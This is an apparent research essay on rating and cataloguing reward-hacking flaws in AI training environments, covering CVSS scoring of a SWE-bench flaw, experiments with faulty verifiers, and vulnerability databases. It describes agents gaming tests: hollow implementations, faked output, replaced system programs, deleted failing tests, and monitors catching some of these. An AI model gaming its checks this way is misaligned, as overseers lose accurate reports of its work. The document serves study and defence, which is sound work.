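The base score is 0 if the impact is 0 or less. Otherwise the formula caps the score at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or more as Critical.

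Two optional steps adjust the result. The *temporal* score multiplies the base score by weights for the maturity of the exploit code, the available fixes and the confidence in the report. None exceeds 1, so they can only lower the score, by about a fifth at most. The *environmental* score lets an organisation replace any base value with its own and state how much it depends on each kind of protection. It multiplies C, I and A by 1.5, 1 or 0.5 for high, medium or low dependence and caps the ISS at 0.915. If the scope changes, b in the impact formula becomes 3.25 × (ISS × 0.9731 − 0.02)^13.

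### The container flaw as a CVSS score

In SWE-bench, the submitted patch can add a file that makes every test report success. An analyst could reasonably describe the flaw as needing local access, low complexity, low privileges and no user interaction. The scope doesn't change, the loss of integrity is high, and nothing happens to confidentiality or availability. The calculation is then:

- ISS = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) = 0.56
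- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83
- Base score = 3.60 + 1.83 = 5.43, which rounds up to 5.5, or Medium

Several of these choices are open to argument. The learner writes the patch with the rights it needs for the task anyway, so one analyst might score privileges as "none". Another might call the attack remote, because the patch arrives from outside the container. Scope is the hardest to settle. The program that counts the passes runs outside the container, which suggests a change of scope, but FIRST treats a component that serves only one application as part of that application's scope.

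| Assumption changed | Score | Rating |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 5.5 | Medium |
| No privileges needed | 6.2 | Medium |
| Attack comes over a network | 6.5 | Medium |
| Scope changes | 6.5 | Medium |
| All three of these | 8.6 | High |
| Loss of integrity is low | 3.3 | Low |
| Original choices, but the developer states a high dependence on integrity | 7.3 | High |

Under CVSS, an attack that damages only integrity can't score above 8.6, so a flaw that only falsifies the reward can't be rated Critical. CVSS reserves that rating for attacks that do more kinds of damage, such as taking over a server. But a verifier provides almost nothing except an accurate reward, so losing it is close to a total loss. The environmental score partly corrects for this, and 7.3 is probably the fairest CVSS score for the flaw.

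None of the metrics measures how many tasks a flaw affects. An analyst who treats each task as a separate product would score a flaw 5.5 whether it affected one task or 500. One who treats the whole benchmark as the product could rate the loss of integrity "low" for a single task and "high" for all of them, with no values in between. This is because the base score is meant to describe the vulnerability. FIRST leaves the number of affected customers to each organisation's own process.

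### Do scorers agree, and does the arithmetic hold up?

Analysts who know CVSS well also disagree. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated certain metrics inconsistently even for very common types of vulnerability. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave different severity ratings to vulnerabilities from the first survey. The follow-up result is more worrying for a repair queue, because a flaw's place in the queue could depend on the day someone scored it. Similarly, most issuers disagreed with the US vulnerability database on at least one component. Most survey participants knew about the problems and still found CVSS useful.

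The best-known criticism of the arithmetic is *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by Spring, Hatleback and colleagues at CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper argues that nobody had justified the formula, either formally or with data. The formula converts ranks such as "low" and "high" into weights such as 0.22 and 0.56, then multiplies them as if they were measured amounts. The paper also objects that organisations use the score as a measure of risk, which it isn't.

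The formula's designers assigned severity groups to real vulnerabilities, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to fit a formula to those judgements, accepting deviations of up to 0.5 points. They did not claim to derive it from theory. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* later tested the fit by comparing the scores with the nearest scoring systems that agreed completely with the maintainers' recorded opinions, and found a mean distance of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40. This answers the complaint that the formula is arbitrary, but only by showing that it reproduces expert opinion. It does not show that the experts ranked the vulnerabilities correctly, and they were not ranking environment flaws.

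Version 4.0, which FIRST released on 1 November 2023, gives up the formula. It also replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* describes how the new scores came about:

1. The designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 sets of similar severity.
2. Experts compared combinations that represented each set.
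3. The designers used those comparisons to put the sets in order.
4. Experts chose where Low, Medium, High and Critical should begin, so that the ratings would stay compatible with version 3.
5. The designers spread the sets over the scores available within each rating.

An analyst now looks up the score of the set and subtracts a little if the vulnerability is milder than the worst case in that set. Suppose the set scores 7.0 and, for simplicity, only two groups of metrics matter. In one group, the next set down scores 6.0 and the vulnerability is halfway towards it, which gives a reduction of 0.5. In the other, the next set down scores 6.6 and the vulnerability is a quarter of the way towards it, which gives a reduction of 0.1. The average reduction is 0.3, so the score is 6.7.

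With the original choices, the container flaw would get the middle level for both access and damage to the vulnerable system, the most severe level for complexity and the mildest for damage to other systems. Version 4.0 still doesn't include a count of tasks, but it assumes a high dependence on integrity unless the organisation says otherwise, so the adjustment that raised the old score to 7.3 is now the default.

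Even this method produces a decimal number from ranked judgements. CERT/CC publishes an implementation that turns the same sets into a decision table and returns only the rating. That suits environment review better, because a developer choosing what to fix needs an order and a few clear groups more than a distinction between 6.5 and 6.7.

### Chance of exploitation, and rankings of whole types

FIRST also maintains the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. CVSS does not estimate this. The EPSS model learns from records of past attacks and from features of each vulnerability, such as its age and whether exploit code is public, and it produces new estimates daily. If the estimates are accurate, about 20 of every 1,000 vulnerabilities with a score of 0.02 will be attacked within 30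 days. A vulnerability can score 9.8 in CVSS and very low in EPSS because few attackers try to exploit it.

Environment reviewers have no comparable record of which flaws models have exploited in training, so they couldn't currently fit a model that predicts exploitation. They also have less need for one, because a developer can run the learner on a task before training and count the exploits.

MITRE ranks whole types of weakness in its CWE Top 25. It counts the CVE records for each type over a recent period, averages their CVSS scores, and rescales both figures so that the lowest type gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

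- Frequency = (records for this type − fewest for any type) / (most for any type − fewest)
- Severity = (average CVSS for this type − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)
- Score = frequency × severity × 100

For example, suppose the counts range from 10 to 1,000 and the averages from 4 to 9. A type with 400 records and an average of 7 has a frequency of 390/990, or 0.39, and a severity of 3/5, or 0.6. Its score is 23.6. The least frequent type scores 0 however severe it is. Scores from different years are not comparable because the extremes change.

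This formula would favour the wrong environment flaws because it counts each record once, and a flaw in a shared verifier would be one record even if it affected every task. In Wang and colleagues' audit, which listed 219 flaws, isolation failures were less common than several other classes, but they could usually be exploited on every task at once, while many flaws in evaluation logic needed separate work on each task. A ranking of environment flaws would have to count the affected tasks, or preferably the training attempts that use them.

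### BenchJack's severity levels

Wang and colleagues had their auditing agent rate each flaw as critical, high, medium or low. Code execution in the evaluator ranked as the most critical class, while injection into a language-model judge and weak string matching ranked as the mildest. The team explains that some classes directly open the verifier to attack, while others may not be exploitable or depend heavily on the task and the judging model.

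These ratings are useful as a first sorting, but they come from a single language model. The published instructions list the four levels without defining them, and require only that each rating reflect the specific task and flaw. Nobody compared the ratings with a second rater's, so the problems with CVSS scorers may well occur here too.

The ratings also don't measure harm in training. Code execution is severe in the ordinary security sense because a model that can run code in the verifier may be able to take over the machine, but a learner trying out answers will seldom write a working attack by chance. Weak string matching is much easier to exploit by chance. In WebArena, where an answer passes if it contains the right string, a learner that hedges by listing several possible answers exploits the flaw.

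A separate rule rates excessive permissions by what they make possible rather than by their effect in isolation. In AgentBench's database tasks, for example, the container's unneeded rights change no score on their own, but combined with the flaw that let an answer run as code, they would have given a model control of the host machine. The rule is sensible, but it makes the rating depend on the other flaws present. If the developer removes the code-execution flaw, the permissions become much less urgent to fix, and their rating has to be updated.

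### Measuring the damage directly

A severity score is a prediction of harm, so the best way to test it is to train models on flawed verifiers and measure the harm. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a setting where they could calculate the correct reward for every attempt.

The learner saw an AI agent's request to use a tool, a list of access rules, and the decision to allow or block the request, and had to explain the decision in a few sentences. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and whether the data contained passwords. This gave 124,416 possible requests, so a program could try every alternative and work out exactly which features had determined the decision.

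The exact reward combined *precision*, the share of cited features that mattered, and *recall*, the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation included. One late explanation cited eight features, three of which mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so the standard formula (twice their product, divided by their sum) gives 0.55.

The researchers then built seven verifiers, each with a fault at one stage, and used them to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every attempt, but its scores did not affect training. Before training, they measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. A verifier that always ranks correctly has a selection error of 0, and one whose scores are unrelated to quality has 0.5.

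The model started with a true reward of 0.731 on unseen rules. Two runs with the exact verifier ended at 0.838 and 0.905, an average of 0.871. The last column shows how far below that average the model ended with each faulty verifier, with two figures where the team ran two random seeds.

| Verifier | Fault | Selection error | True reward lost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sufficiency | Rewards citing enough features and ignores extra ones | 0.209 | 0.204, 0.232 |
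| Recall only | Also ignores extra features, by a different formula | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| Outcome only | Checks only that the explanation states the right decision | 0.453 | 0.158 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature as cited or not, at random | 0.080 | 0.051 |
| Noise, 15% | The same, more often | 0.192 | 0.193, 0.223 |
| Noise, 30% | The same, more often still | 0.351 | 0.230 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell related features apart | 0.036 | 0.027, 0.065 |
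| Outdated rules | Works from a list with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.003, 0.031 |
| Language-model judge | Claude Haiku decides which features the text cites | 0.090 | 0.006 |

The two exact runs differ by 0.067, so the losses in the last three rows and the loss from 5% noise are within ordinary variation.

The verifiers harmed training in different ways. Under the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to cite almost everything, and its true reward fell below the starting level while the verifier gave a reward of 0.940. The outcome-only verifier gave almost every attempt full marks, so attempts at the same task had the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The noisy verifiers made the reward less reliable on every step without pushing the model towards any particular trick.

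A verifier with outdated rules can be wrong often and still do little harm. Deleting the most influential rule from one list changed 10.1% of decisions, but the selection error was only 0.042 because the verifier still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. Training compares attempts at the same task, so it depends mainly on the ranking. A severity score based on the share of wrong verdicts would rate this flaw too high.

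Arunkumar and colleagues also conclude that optimistic verifiers, which score too high on average, did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same ranking error. That figure depends on multiplying the selection error by the share of steps that produced an update, which is small for the optimistic verifiers because their rewards often reached the maximum. Fitting the published results to selection error alone, by the same method, gives a slope of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, so optimistic verifiers no longer look more damaging. In the table, too, 15% noise and the sufficiency verifier had similar selection errors and did similar damage.

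The replications support the conclusion more strongly. The team repeated the experiment in different software, with a second model (Phi-3.5-mini) and several other changes. In these runs, the noisy verifiers reduced performance by 0.018 to 0.071, while the sufficiency verifier reduced it by 0.083 and the recall-only verifier by 0.122 under matched settings. The steeper effect of optimistic verifiers also reappeared, with a ratio of 3.2, but the uncertainty range was 1.0 to 10.5.

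The sufficiency verifier did harm in all ten further runs, but the size of the damage did not replicate. The loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. None of the explanations the researchers tested, including the precision of the model's weights and the number of trainable parameters, accounted for the gap. One result suggests that a learner's ability matters. With more preliminary training, Phi's starting point rose and the damage increased from 0.017 to 0.087.

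Severity also depends on the training set-up, so the same flaw can be moderate in one company's training and disastrous in another's. An earlier version of the training program had no limit on the size of each update, used a higher learning rate and compared fewer attempts. With 15% noise, its true reward collapsed to 0.083, whereas the later version's settled at 0.678. The two figures come from tests of different sizes, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

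These experiments cover one kind of task and models of at most about four billion parameters, and several of the results come from a single run. None of them tests a flaw that lets the learner tamper with the verifier. They are still better evidence about harm in training than any of the security scores, and they suggest separating selection error from damage. Selection error is a property of the verifier and stayed much the same across set-ups, while the damage also depended on the learner and the training program. CVSS similarly separates its base score from its environmental score.

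### What a score for training needs

| Quantity | How a reviewer can measure it | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | Run the exploit on every task that uses the verifier | Yes |
| Reward gap between the exploit and honest work | Score the exploit and a sample of the learner's honest attempts | Yes, for a given learner |
| Chance of being sampled | Count exploits among the untrained learner's attempts | Yes, except for rare exploits |
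| Detectability | Plant known exploits and count how many the monitors catch | Partly |
| Harm from the habit learned | Train a model on the flaw and test it elsewhere | Only with pilot runs |

The *share of tasks affected* should come with a note on whether the same exploit works on all of them. In Li and colleagues' small experiment, one wrong answer that worked on every problem did more harm than a different wrong answer for each problem.

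The *reward gap* changes with the learner, so a developer should measure it again when the model improves or the tasks become harder.

The gap between an exploit and honest work can't measure the severity of a false rejection, because there is no exploit. Selection error can cover both kinds of flaw. In the sorting task with three visible tests, two attempts sorted properly, three stored the answers and three failed, which gives 12 pairs of a correct attempt and a wrong one. The verifier ranks six pairs correctly and ties on the six that involve stored answers. Each tie counts as half an error, so the selection error is 3/12, or 0.25. In the Pylint task, four of eight attempts were correct but only one guessed the required function name. That gives 16 pairs and 12 ties, so the error is 6/16, or 0.375. By this measure the false rejections are the worse flaw. The method requires knowing which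 attempts are really correct, so it suits a sample that a person can check.

The *chance of being sampled* matters less than it seems, because in the simplest model of training a rare hack still takes over if it appears at all, only later than a common one. Reviewers can directly measure how often common exploits occur. If none appears in 1,000 attempts, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, but a run of 50,000 attempts could still contain up to 150 exploits. Telling an agent to cheat can reveal that a rare exploit exists, but not how often the learner would find it.

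*Detectability* depends on what the developer monitors. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, the explanations that cited everything were no longer than usual, so a check on length would have missed them. A count of cited features showed the change within the first third of training. Developers can plant exploits to test how well a monitor works, but the results apply only to exploits like the planted ones.

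*Harm from the habit* is the hardest to estimate. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the model trained on the sufficiency verifier with real access rules it had never seen. It still cited nearly every feature, but the score did not reveal this. Its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of any version, because citing everything happens to score well on those rules. Findings on wider misbehaviour after reward hacking also vary too much for a reviewer to assign a number in advance. For now, reviewers would have to use a rough label, such as whether the exploit alters the scoring process or only takes advantage of a weak test.

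The first three quantities are real counts and rates, so multiplying them makes sense, unlike multiplying CVSS's ranks. Suppose a run has 50,000 attempts spread evenly over 500 tasks, and two flaws each have a reward gap of 0.7. One resembles the container flaw and affects every task, but only one attempt in 10,000 uses it at first. The other is a gap in a single task's tests, which one in ten attempts at that task uses.

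| | Flaw in every task | Flaw in one task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts that use the flaw if the learner's behaviour doesn't change | 5 | 10 |
| Extra reward from those attempts | 3.5 | 7 |
| Attempts that could use it if the hack takes over | 50,000 | 100 |
| Extra reward in that case | 35,000 | 70 |

The flaw in the shared verifier is far more dangerous than the single-task flaw, because it has a more than 99% chance of appearing during the run and its upper limit is 500 times as high. The developer can also drop one flawed task from training, but dropping every task that shares a verifier would mean losing the whole environment. A score based on current behaviour would still rank the single-task flaw first. A useful score would therefore report both the current rate and the upper limit, and list detectability and the kind of habit as separate ratings, much as CVSS publishes the individual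 values alongside the total.

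## Would shared identifiers and a public catalogue of environment flaws help?

A severity score is of little use to other teams unless they can tell which flaw it describes. In software security, a system introduced in 1999 addresses this by giving each publicly known vulnerability a number. Numbering would also suit flaws in public benchmarks and in verifiers that many tasks share. It would help less with private tasks, because few people could look them up and their suppliers have little reason to report flaws. A published catalogue of ways to cheat can also end up in the next model's training data, a risk that is milder in software security.

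### One flaw under three names

Lists of flaws are older than CVE. By February 1973, Jerome Saltzer of MIT had written "Repaired Security Bugs in Multics", a list of five flaws in an early multi-user operating system. Two let users gain privileges they should not have had, and three let them disrupt the system. The list was partly private at first, to keep the details from spreading before repairs were ready.

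By the late 1990s, security tools and databases listed the same vulnerabilities under different names. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes MITRE's trouble in combining the output of its own security tools. One vulnerability, known since 1991, let outsiders into files shared over a network by guessing identifiers. The X-Force database listed it as "nfs-guess", and the scanner CyberCop called it "NFS file handle guessing check". A public advisory covered it together with other flaws, under a title about patches for Sun's operating system. Only an expert who read all three descriptions could tell that they covered the same vulnerability.

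Nobody could say how many flaws that file-sharing system had either, because CyberCop had 13 tests for it, X-Force returned 20 entries and a third database returned four. Comparing ten such databases directly means maintaining 45 mappings, one for each pair, while a common list needs only ten.

Mann and Christey proposed a plain list with no classification. They pointed out that chemists used simple lists of elements from 1787, when Lavoisier and his colleagues listed 33, until Mendeleev's periodic table appeared in 1869. Security also began with a list, CVE, in 1999, and the first draft of its classification, CWE, followed in 2006. MITRE formed an editorial board of 12 companies and research organisations in May 1999 to agree on the first CVE entries, according to *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, and launched the list that September.

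A list also has to settle what counts as one entry. Mann and Christey wanted entries more specific than "buffer overflow" but more general than a single fault in one piece of software. The same question arises for environments such as KernelBench, whose tasks share a scoring program with a clock that submitted code can alter. Zhong and colleagues note that 100 separate repairers would each reinvent the same check. That flaw should have one identifier, because 100 identifiers would hide the fact that one repair is enough.

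### From a private report to a public record

A vulnerability usually becomes a CVE record through *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder gives the supplier time to repair the product before anyone publishes the details:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the supplier.
2. A *CVE Numbering Authority* reserves an identifier, which consists of a year and a serial number. Companies such as Microsoft and Red Hat do this for their own products. Coordinators such as CERT/CC can cover products that have no authority of their own, and MITRE acts as the main authority.
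3. The supplier prepares a fix. Until publication, the public entry shows only that somebody has reserved the number, but everyone involved can already use it in correspondence.
4. The supplier and the finder publish the flaw and the fix, ideally together.
5. NIST copies the record into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and may add a severity score, a list of affected products and a CWE label. NIST calls this step *enrichment*.

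Publishing a flaw helps both users and attackers. In a recent case, an AI research agent found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust software. Google's analysts saw one group of attackers using it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within the week (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). Customers had to install the fix within days to stay ahead of the attackers.

Suppliers and issuers also disagree about what deserves a record. A supplier has wide discretion over reports about its own product, so it can bury an embarrassing one. Since 2023 a project called !CVE has collected vulnerabilities that suppliers refused to recognise. Issuers, in turn, sometimes overrate a bug. In August 2023 the NVD gave a score of 9.8 to a bug in old versions of curl, a widely used data-transfer program. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, replied that the bug was not a security problem and that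 he had fixed it almost four years earlier. MITRE declined to withdraw the record, and the NVD later cut the score to 3.3.

### Funding, backlog and the flood of 2026

The US government pays MITRE to run CVE, and in April 2025 the contract came within a day of lapsing. An 11-month extension kept the programme going. In March 2026 the acting director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors CVE, said the programme was fully funded.

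The NVD's difficulties are harder to solve with money alone. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. Since 15 April 2026 it has enriched only the records it considers most likely to have widespread impact. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the issuer has supplied one.

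The flood then grew. The figures below come from different counters, so small differences between them mean little.

| Counter | Period | New CVE records |
|---|---|---:|
| CVE.ICU, a tracking site | All of 2025 | 48,150 |
| National Vulnerability Database | 1 January to 27 July 2026 | 45,207 |
| CISA | 2026, as published in late September | More than 67,000 |
| CVE.ICU | 1 January to 14 November 2026 | 97,664 |
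| VulnCheck, a security company | 1 January to 13 November 2026 | 100,222 |

The NVD figure comes from Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026), CISA's from Greig, and the other three from Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Google counted 10,740 disclosures in August, more than the 9,999 records that the original four-digit numbering scheme allowed for a year.

A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the growth in CVE identifiers to searches with AI tools, and large suppliers are searching their own code. Google fixed 433 bugs in one Chrome update in July, 401 of them reported by its own staff, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. The count also rose because the CVE Program now lets more organisations issue identifiers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard.

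VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, a share that has held steady. The US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities showed no rise up to July, but Google counted 141 new ones exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

An environment catalogue would quickly run into the same problem, because AI auditors find environment flaws cheaply too. Terminal Wrench used more than 40,000 adversarial trials to produce its list of a few hundred tasks. If every hackable task had its own hand-checked record, the catalogue would need more staff than anyone is likely to fund. It could reduce the work by giving each shared flaw one record and asking whoever reports a flaw to supply the details. CISA and NIST are still looking for a solution for software. NIST asked the public in August 2026 how to modernise its database, and a month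 later CISA set out a framework for better CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

### Collections that come close

*Terminal Wrench* is the nearest thing to a CVE list for environments. It identifies particular tasks in public benchmarks, and each entry includes the original task and transcripts of models obtaining the reward without doing the work, which is stronger evidence than most CVE records contain. The April 2026 release contains 331 hackable tasks and 3,632 such transcripts, plus 2,352 transcripts of ordinary successful attempts for comparison.

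A stable, shared identifier for each task would have prevented a small error in the figure that Zhong and colleagues reported in June. They reported 16%, which is 323 out of 1,968. That total counts 108 tasks twice, because two pairs of the source benchmarks overlap by 88 and 20 tasks, while the 323 excludes duplicates. Without the duplicates, the total is 1,860, the number of tasks the April release started from, and the rate is 17.4%.

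The dataset labels its transcripts by what the model did. The largest of its 11 categories, "hollow-implementation", covers work that passes the tests but contains no real logic, and it includes 2,243 transcripts, or 62%. Others include faking expected output (1,071) and replacing system programs (428), and a transcript can have several labels. These labels are useful to someone building a monitor, but they don't identify what a developer needs to repair. A hollow solution may pass because the tests check too few cases, check only that a file exists, or rely on a message that the solution prints.

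One task in the SETA benchmark asks the model to set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Models passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replacing the program that reports resolutions with one that printed the expected answer. Blocking any one of these leaves the others open. A catalogue of exploits would list all three separately, but a catalogue of flaws would need only one entry, because they all rely on the verifier accepting reports from programs the model can replace.

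The transcripts also make it possible to test monitors, which a plain list would not. A GPT-5.4 monitor, set to raise false alarms on 5% of honest attempts, caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the model's reasoning and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results.

The website *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, taken from public posts. It presents them as reports, not verified events. A language model assigned the labels, and the published set includes only those with at least 90% confidence. Most of the reports concern agents that did more than the user asked or behaved badly in some other way. Only 217 (6%) are labelled "reward hacking", and 45 are labelled "test tampering".

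These entries identify incidents in everyday use. A user whose coding agent deleted a failing test can describe the deletion but cannot say which training environment, if any, caused the habit. Developers could still use the collection to learn which habits matter to users, but it does not identify the environment, its version or the flaw, which they would need to make a repair.

A third effort is still only a plan. On 14 November 2026, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) announced in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that their community in China intends to place staff inside Chinese AI companies to find and repair broken environments from outside suppliers. They also want to publish seasonal reports on the failure modes they see and extra reports on individual cases. They say that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through version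 history. Readers could learn from such reports which types of flaw are common, but buyers couldn't check whether they had bought a flawed environment unless the reports named it.

### What public run logs made possible

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST makes the best argument for openness. SWE-bench's public repository includes logs and transcripts for its leaderboard entries. After the version-history loophole became known, outsiders could use those logs to work out how far it had affected the published results, without needing the cooperation of each company that had submitted a score.

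CAISI's own tests benefited similarly. Its staff had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not state a clear preference, so the staff learned of the difference from transcripts that the others had posted.

Both cases involve a public benchmark and complete logs. They are good evidence that publishing runs helps people assess a flaw after its discovery. They are weaker evidence for a catalogue, because an entry would not have shown which scores the loophole had inflated unless it linked to the affected runs. CAISI suggests that evaluators who want to keep some tasks secret could publish transcripts for a representative subset.

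### Private tasks and their suppliers

CVE developed around software that suppliers had released to the public. For much of its history, flaws in a program that a company wrote for its own use would not get identifiers, since nobody outside the company needed them. Flaws in a task that an AI developer builds and uses alone don't need public identifiers either, because the developer's internal bug tracker is enough.

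An environment that a supplier sells to several developers is a harder case. Each buyer needs to know about a flaw, and each may have a modified copy. But there are few buyers and the supplier knows them all, so a private message would reach them as well as a public record would. A public record would help more when buyers are unsure what their environment contains, for instance because the supplier built its tasks from open projects and reused someone else's verifier. If the flaw in that verifier had a public identifier, a buyer could ask the supplier whether the environment has that specific flaw.

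Environment suppliers have a reason not to publish flaws. Buyers judge an environment mainly by its resistance to reward hacking, so every published flaw counts against the product. Software suppliers are under the same pressure, but their customers must install fixes themselves, which makes the fixes hard to keep secret. An environment supplier can often send a corrected task without explaining what changed. Buyers also have a reason to keep flaws to themselves, since a developer that pays engineers to find one gains nothing by telling a competitor that trains on the same tasks.

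Based on conversations with staff at Chinese companies, CMLKevin and Sun report that project leads prefer to put senior researchers on improving capabilities, and that people there widely regard slower development as too costly. They estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. Teams this small are unlikely to have time to write public flaw reports.

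Contracts could change the incentives. A buyer can require the supplier to report known flaws as well as fix them, and can pay less for tasks without a flaw history. This would work without a public list, though a shared format would make the reports easier to compare.

### Tasks that change

A CVE record normally lists the affected versions of a product. Environments change at least as often as products, and their instructions, workspace and verifier can each change separately. A repaired verifier might fix the flaw in one copy of a task while an older copy remains in use elsewhere under the same name.

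The security databases show that upkeep takes a lot of work. NIST used to reanalyse every modified record. Since April 2026, it has reanalysed a record only when it knows that the change materially affects data NIST added.

Version history matters more for environments than for software, because repairing an environment does not remove a habit the model learned from the flawed version. Developers therefore need to know which version each training run used. Suppose a supplier repairs a task in March and a researcher publishes the flaw in June. A developer who trained on the task in February has to search the model's old attempts for the exploit, but one who first used it in April does not. A catalogue entry is useful to these developers only if it gives the date and version of the repair. A fingerprint of the task's files, a short code that changes when any file does, would identify versions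 more reliably than a name.

### When the catalogue becomes training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, so a public catalogue could end up in the training data. *consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that published descriptions of what dangerous AI might do could make models more likely to do it. Three sets of experiments bear on this, and they differ in the text they gave the models.

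EleutherAI fine-tuned the GPT-OSS and Qwen models on 371 worked examples of cheating from a collection called djinn. The examples covered 13 of the 26 types of exploit, and EleutherAI tested the models on the other 13.

| After fine-tuning | Held-out exploits, when asked to look for them | Held-out exploits, when not asked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |

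Both models were about equally able to cheat and differed mainly in how willing they were, so a developer could not judge the risk from another company's model. In most cases, the training made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, but a few exploits appeared only after training. Worked examples seem to affect these models' tendencies more than their abilities.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested the effect of training on documents that discuss reward hacking without showing how to do it. A model wrote two sets of documents, one claiming that Claude, Anthropic's model, often hacks rewards and the other claiming that it never does. The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set, and fell to 3.5% after training on the second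 set instead. For Haiku, a smaller model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. One of the other models did not hack more after the first set, and another did not hack less after the second.

Those percentages mostly measure mild behaviour, such as writing an overexcited product review when the request invited one. In the test closest to an environment exploit, the model could overwrite code to pass its own tests. Models attempted this in 0.09% of cases after the first set of documents, compared with 0.02% without them. Realistic further training reduced that rate to about zero, though small effects on milder behaviour sometimes remained. The team calls the work preliminary.

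A catalogue would also add far less text. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. A catalogue of 50 entries with 1,000 tokens each would contain 50,000 tokens, over a thousand times fewer, and ordinary training would mix them with much more unrelated text. Discussion and copies would increase that figure, but probably not a thousandfold. The first set of documents also made claims about how Claude behaves, whereas an entry about a verifier that restores too few files does not. By this reasoning, collections of stories about misbehaving agents resemble the harmful documents more closely than a catalogue of environment flaws would.

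Text that describes particular tricks falls between the two. In the Anthropic study of hacking in production coding environments, some models were first trained on ordinary text mixed with 1% invented documents about possible hacks. The documents did not by themselves make the models misbehave more broadly, but they made the models better at hacking in later training.

That finding matters most for obscure exploits. An exploit that a model would try once in a million attempts will probably never appear in a run of 25,600 attempts. If reading about it raises the rate to one in a thousand, it should appear about 26 times, and training can then reinforce it. Models find common tricks, such as storing the expected answers, without reading about them. The most harmful text is therefore a recipe for a rare exploit that works on a widely used verifier.

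### Withholding, marking and restricting

*Publishing flaw types without exploits* removes the recipes and worked examples, which had the clearest effect in these experiments. An entry can still give reviewers specifics by naming the kinds of settings file that a test program loads on its own and describing a harmless check that exposes the mistake, without including the contents of a file that fakes the results.

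In software security, publishing a flaw without its exploit delays attackers only briefly. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched software, read the announcements and build the exploit. A learner doesn't normally do that research during a training task, and a developer can prevent it by cutting off internet access. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. Withholding exploits should therefore work better against a learner than against software attackers.

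*Marking files for exclusion from training* takes little effort. Some benchmark publishers put a fixed random string in their files so that developers can filter them out, and a model that can complete the string has probably seen a file containing it. But the method depends on every developer applying the filter, and people who quote or summarise an entry will leave the string out. It is a reasonable precaution for full transcripts, which few people copy by hand, but it gives short descriptions little protection. CAISI suggests stronger measures for written solutions, such as sharing them only on request or making them harder to collect automatically. It also found that its AI reviewers caught unintended solutions more reliably when they could compare them with the intended ones, so hiding the solutions too well would hamper people looking for cheating.

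*Sharing within a closed group* suits private environments and complete exploits. Suppliers and developers could exchange transcripts and working attacks under an agreement, much as someone who finds a software flaw shares the details with the software's supplier before disclosure. Members would have to overcome their reluctance to help competitors. The group would also exclude academics, small companies and most people who train open models, and outsiders could not check its claims as they checked the SWE-bench results.

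Mann and Christey rejected restricted lists because a common reference has to be freely distributable. X-Force was among the most complete vulnerability databases of its time, but its owners held the copyright, so it could not fill that role. The 1973 Multics list and the modern embargo offer a compromise, because both withhold details only until a repair exists. For an environment, the closed group could keep the working exploit while a public entry gives the identifier, the type of flaw, the affected versions and the date of the repair. The public entry would contain nothing that a learner could copy, but developers could use it to work out which of their training runs to search.
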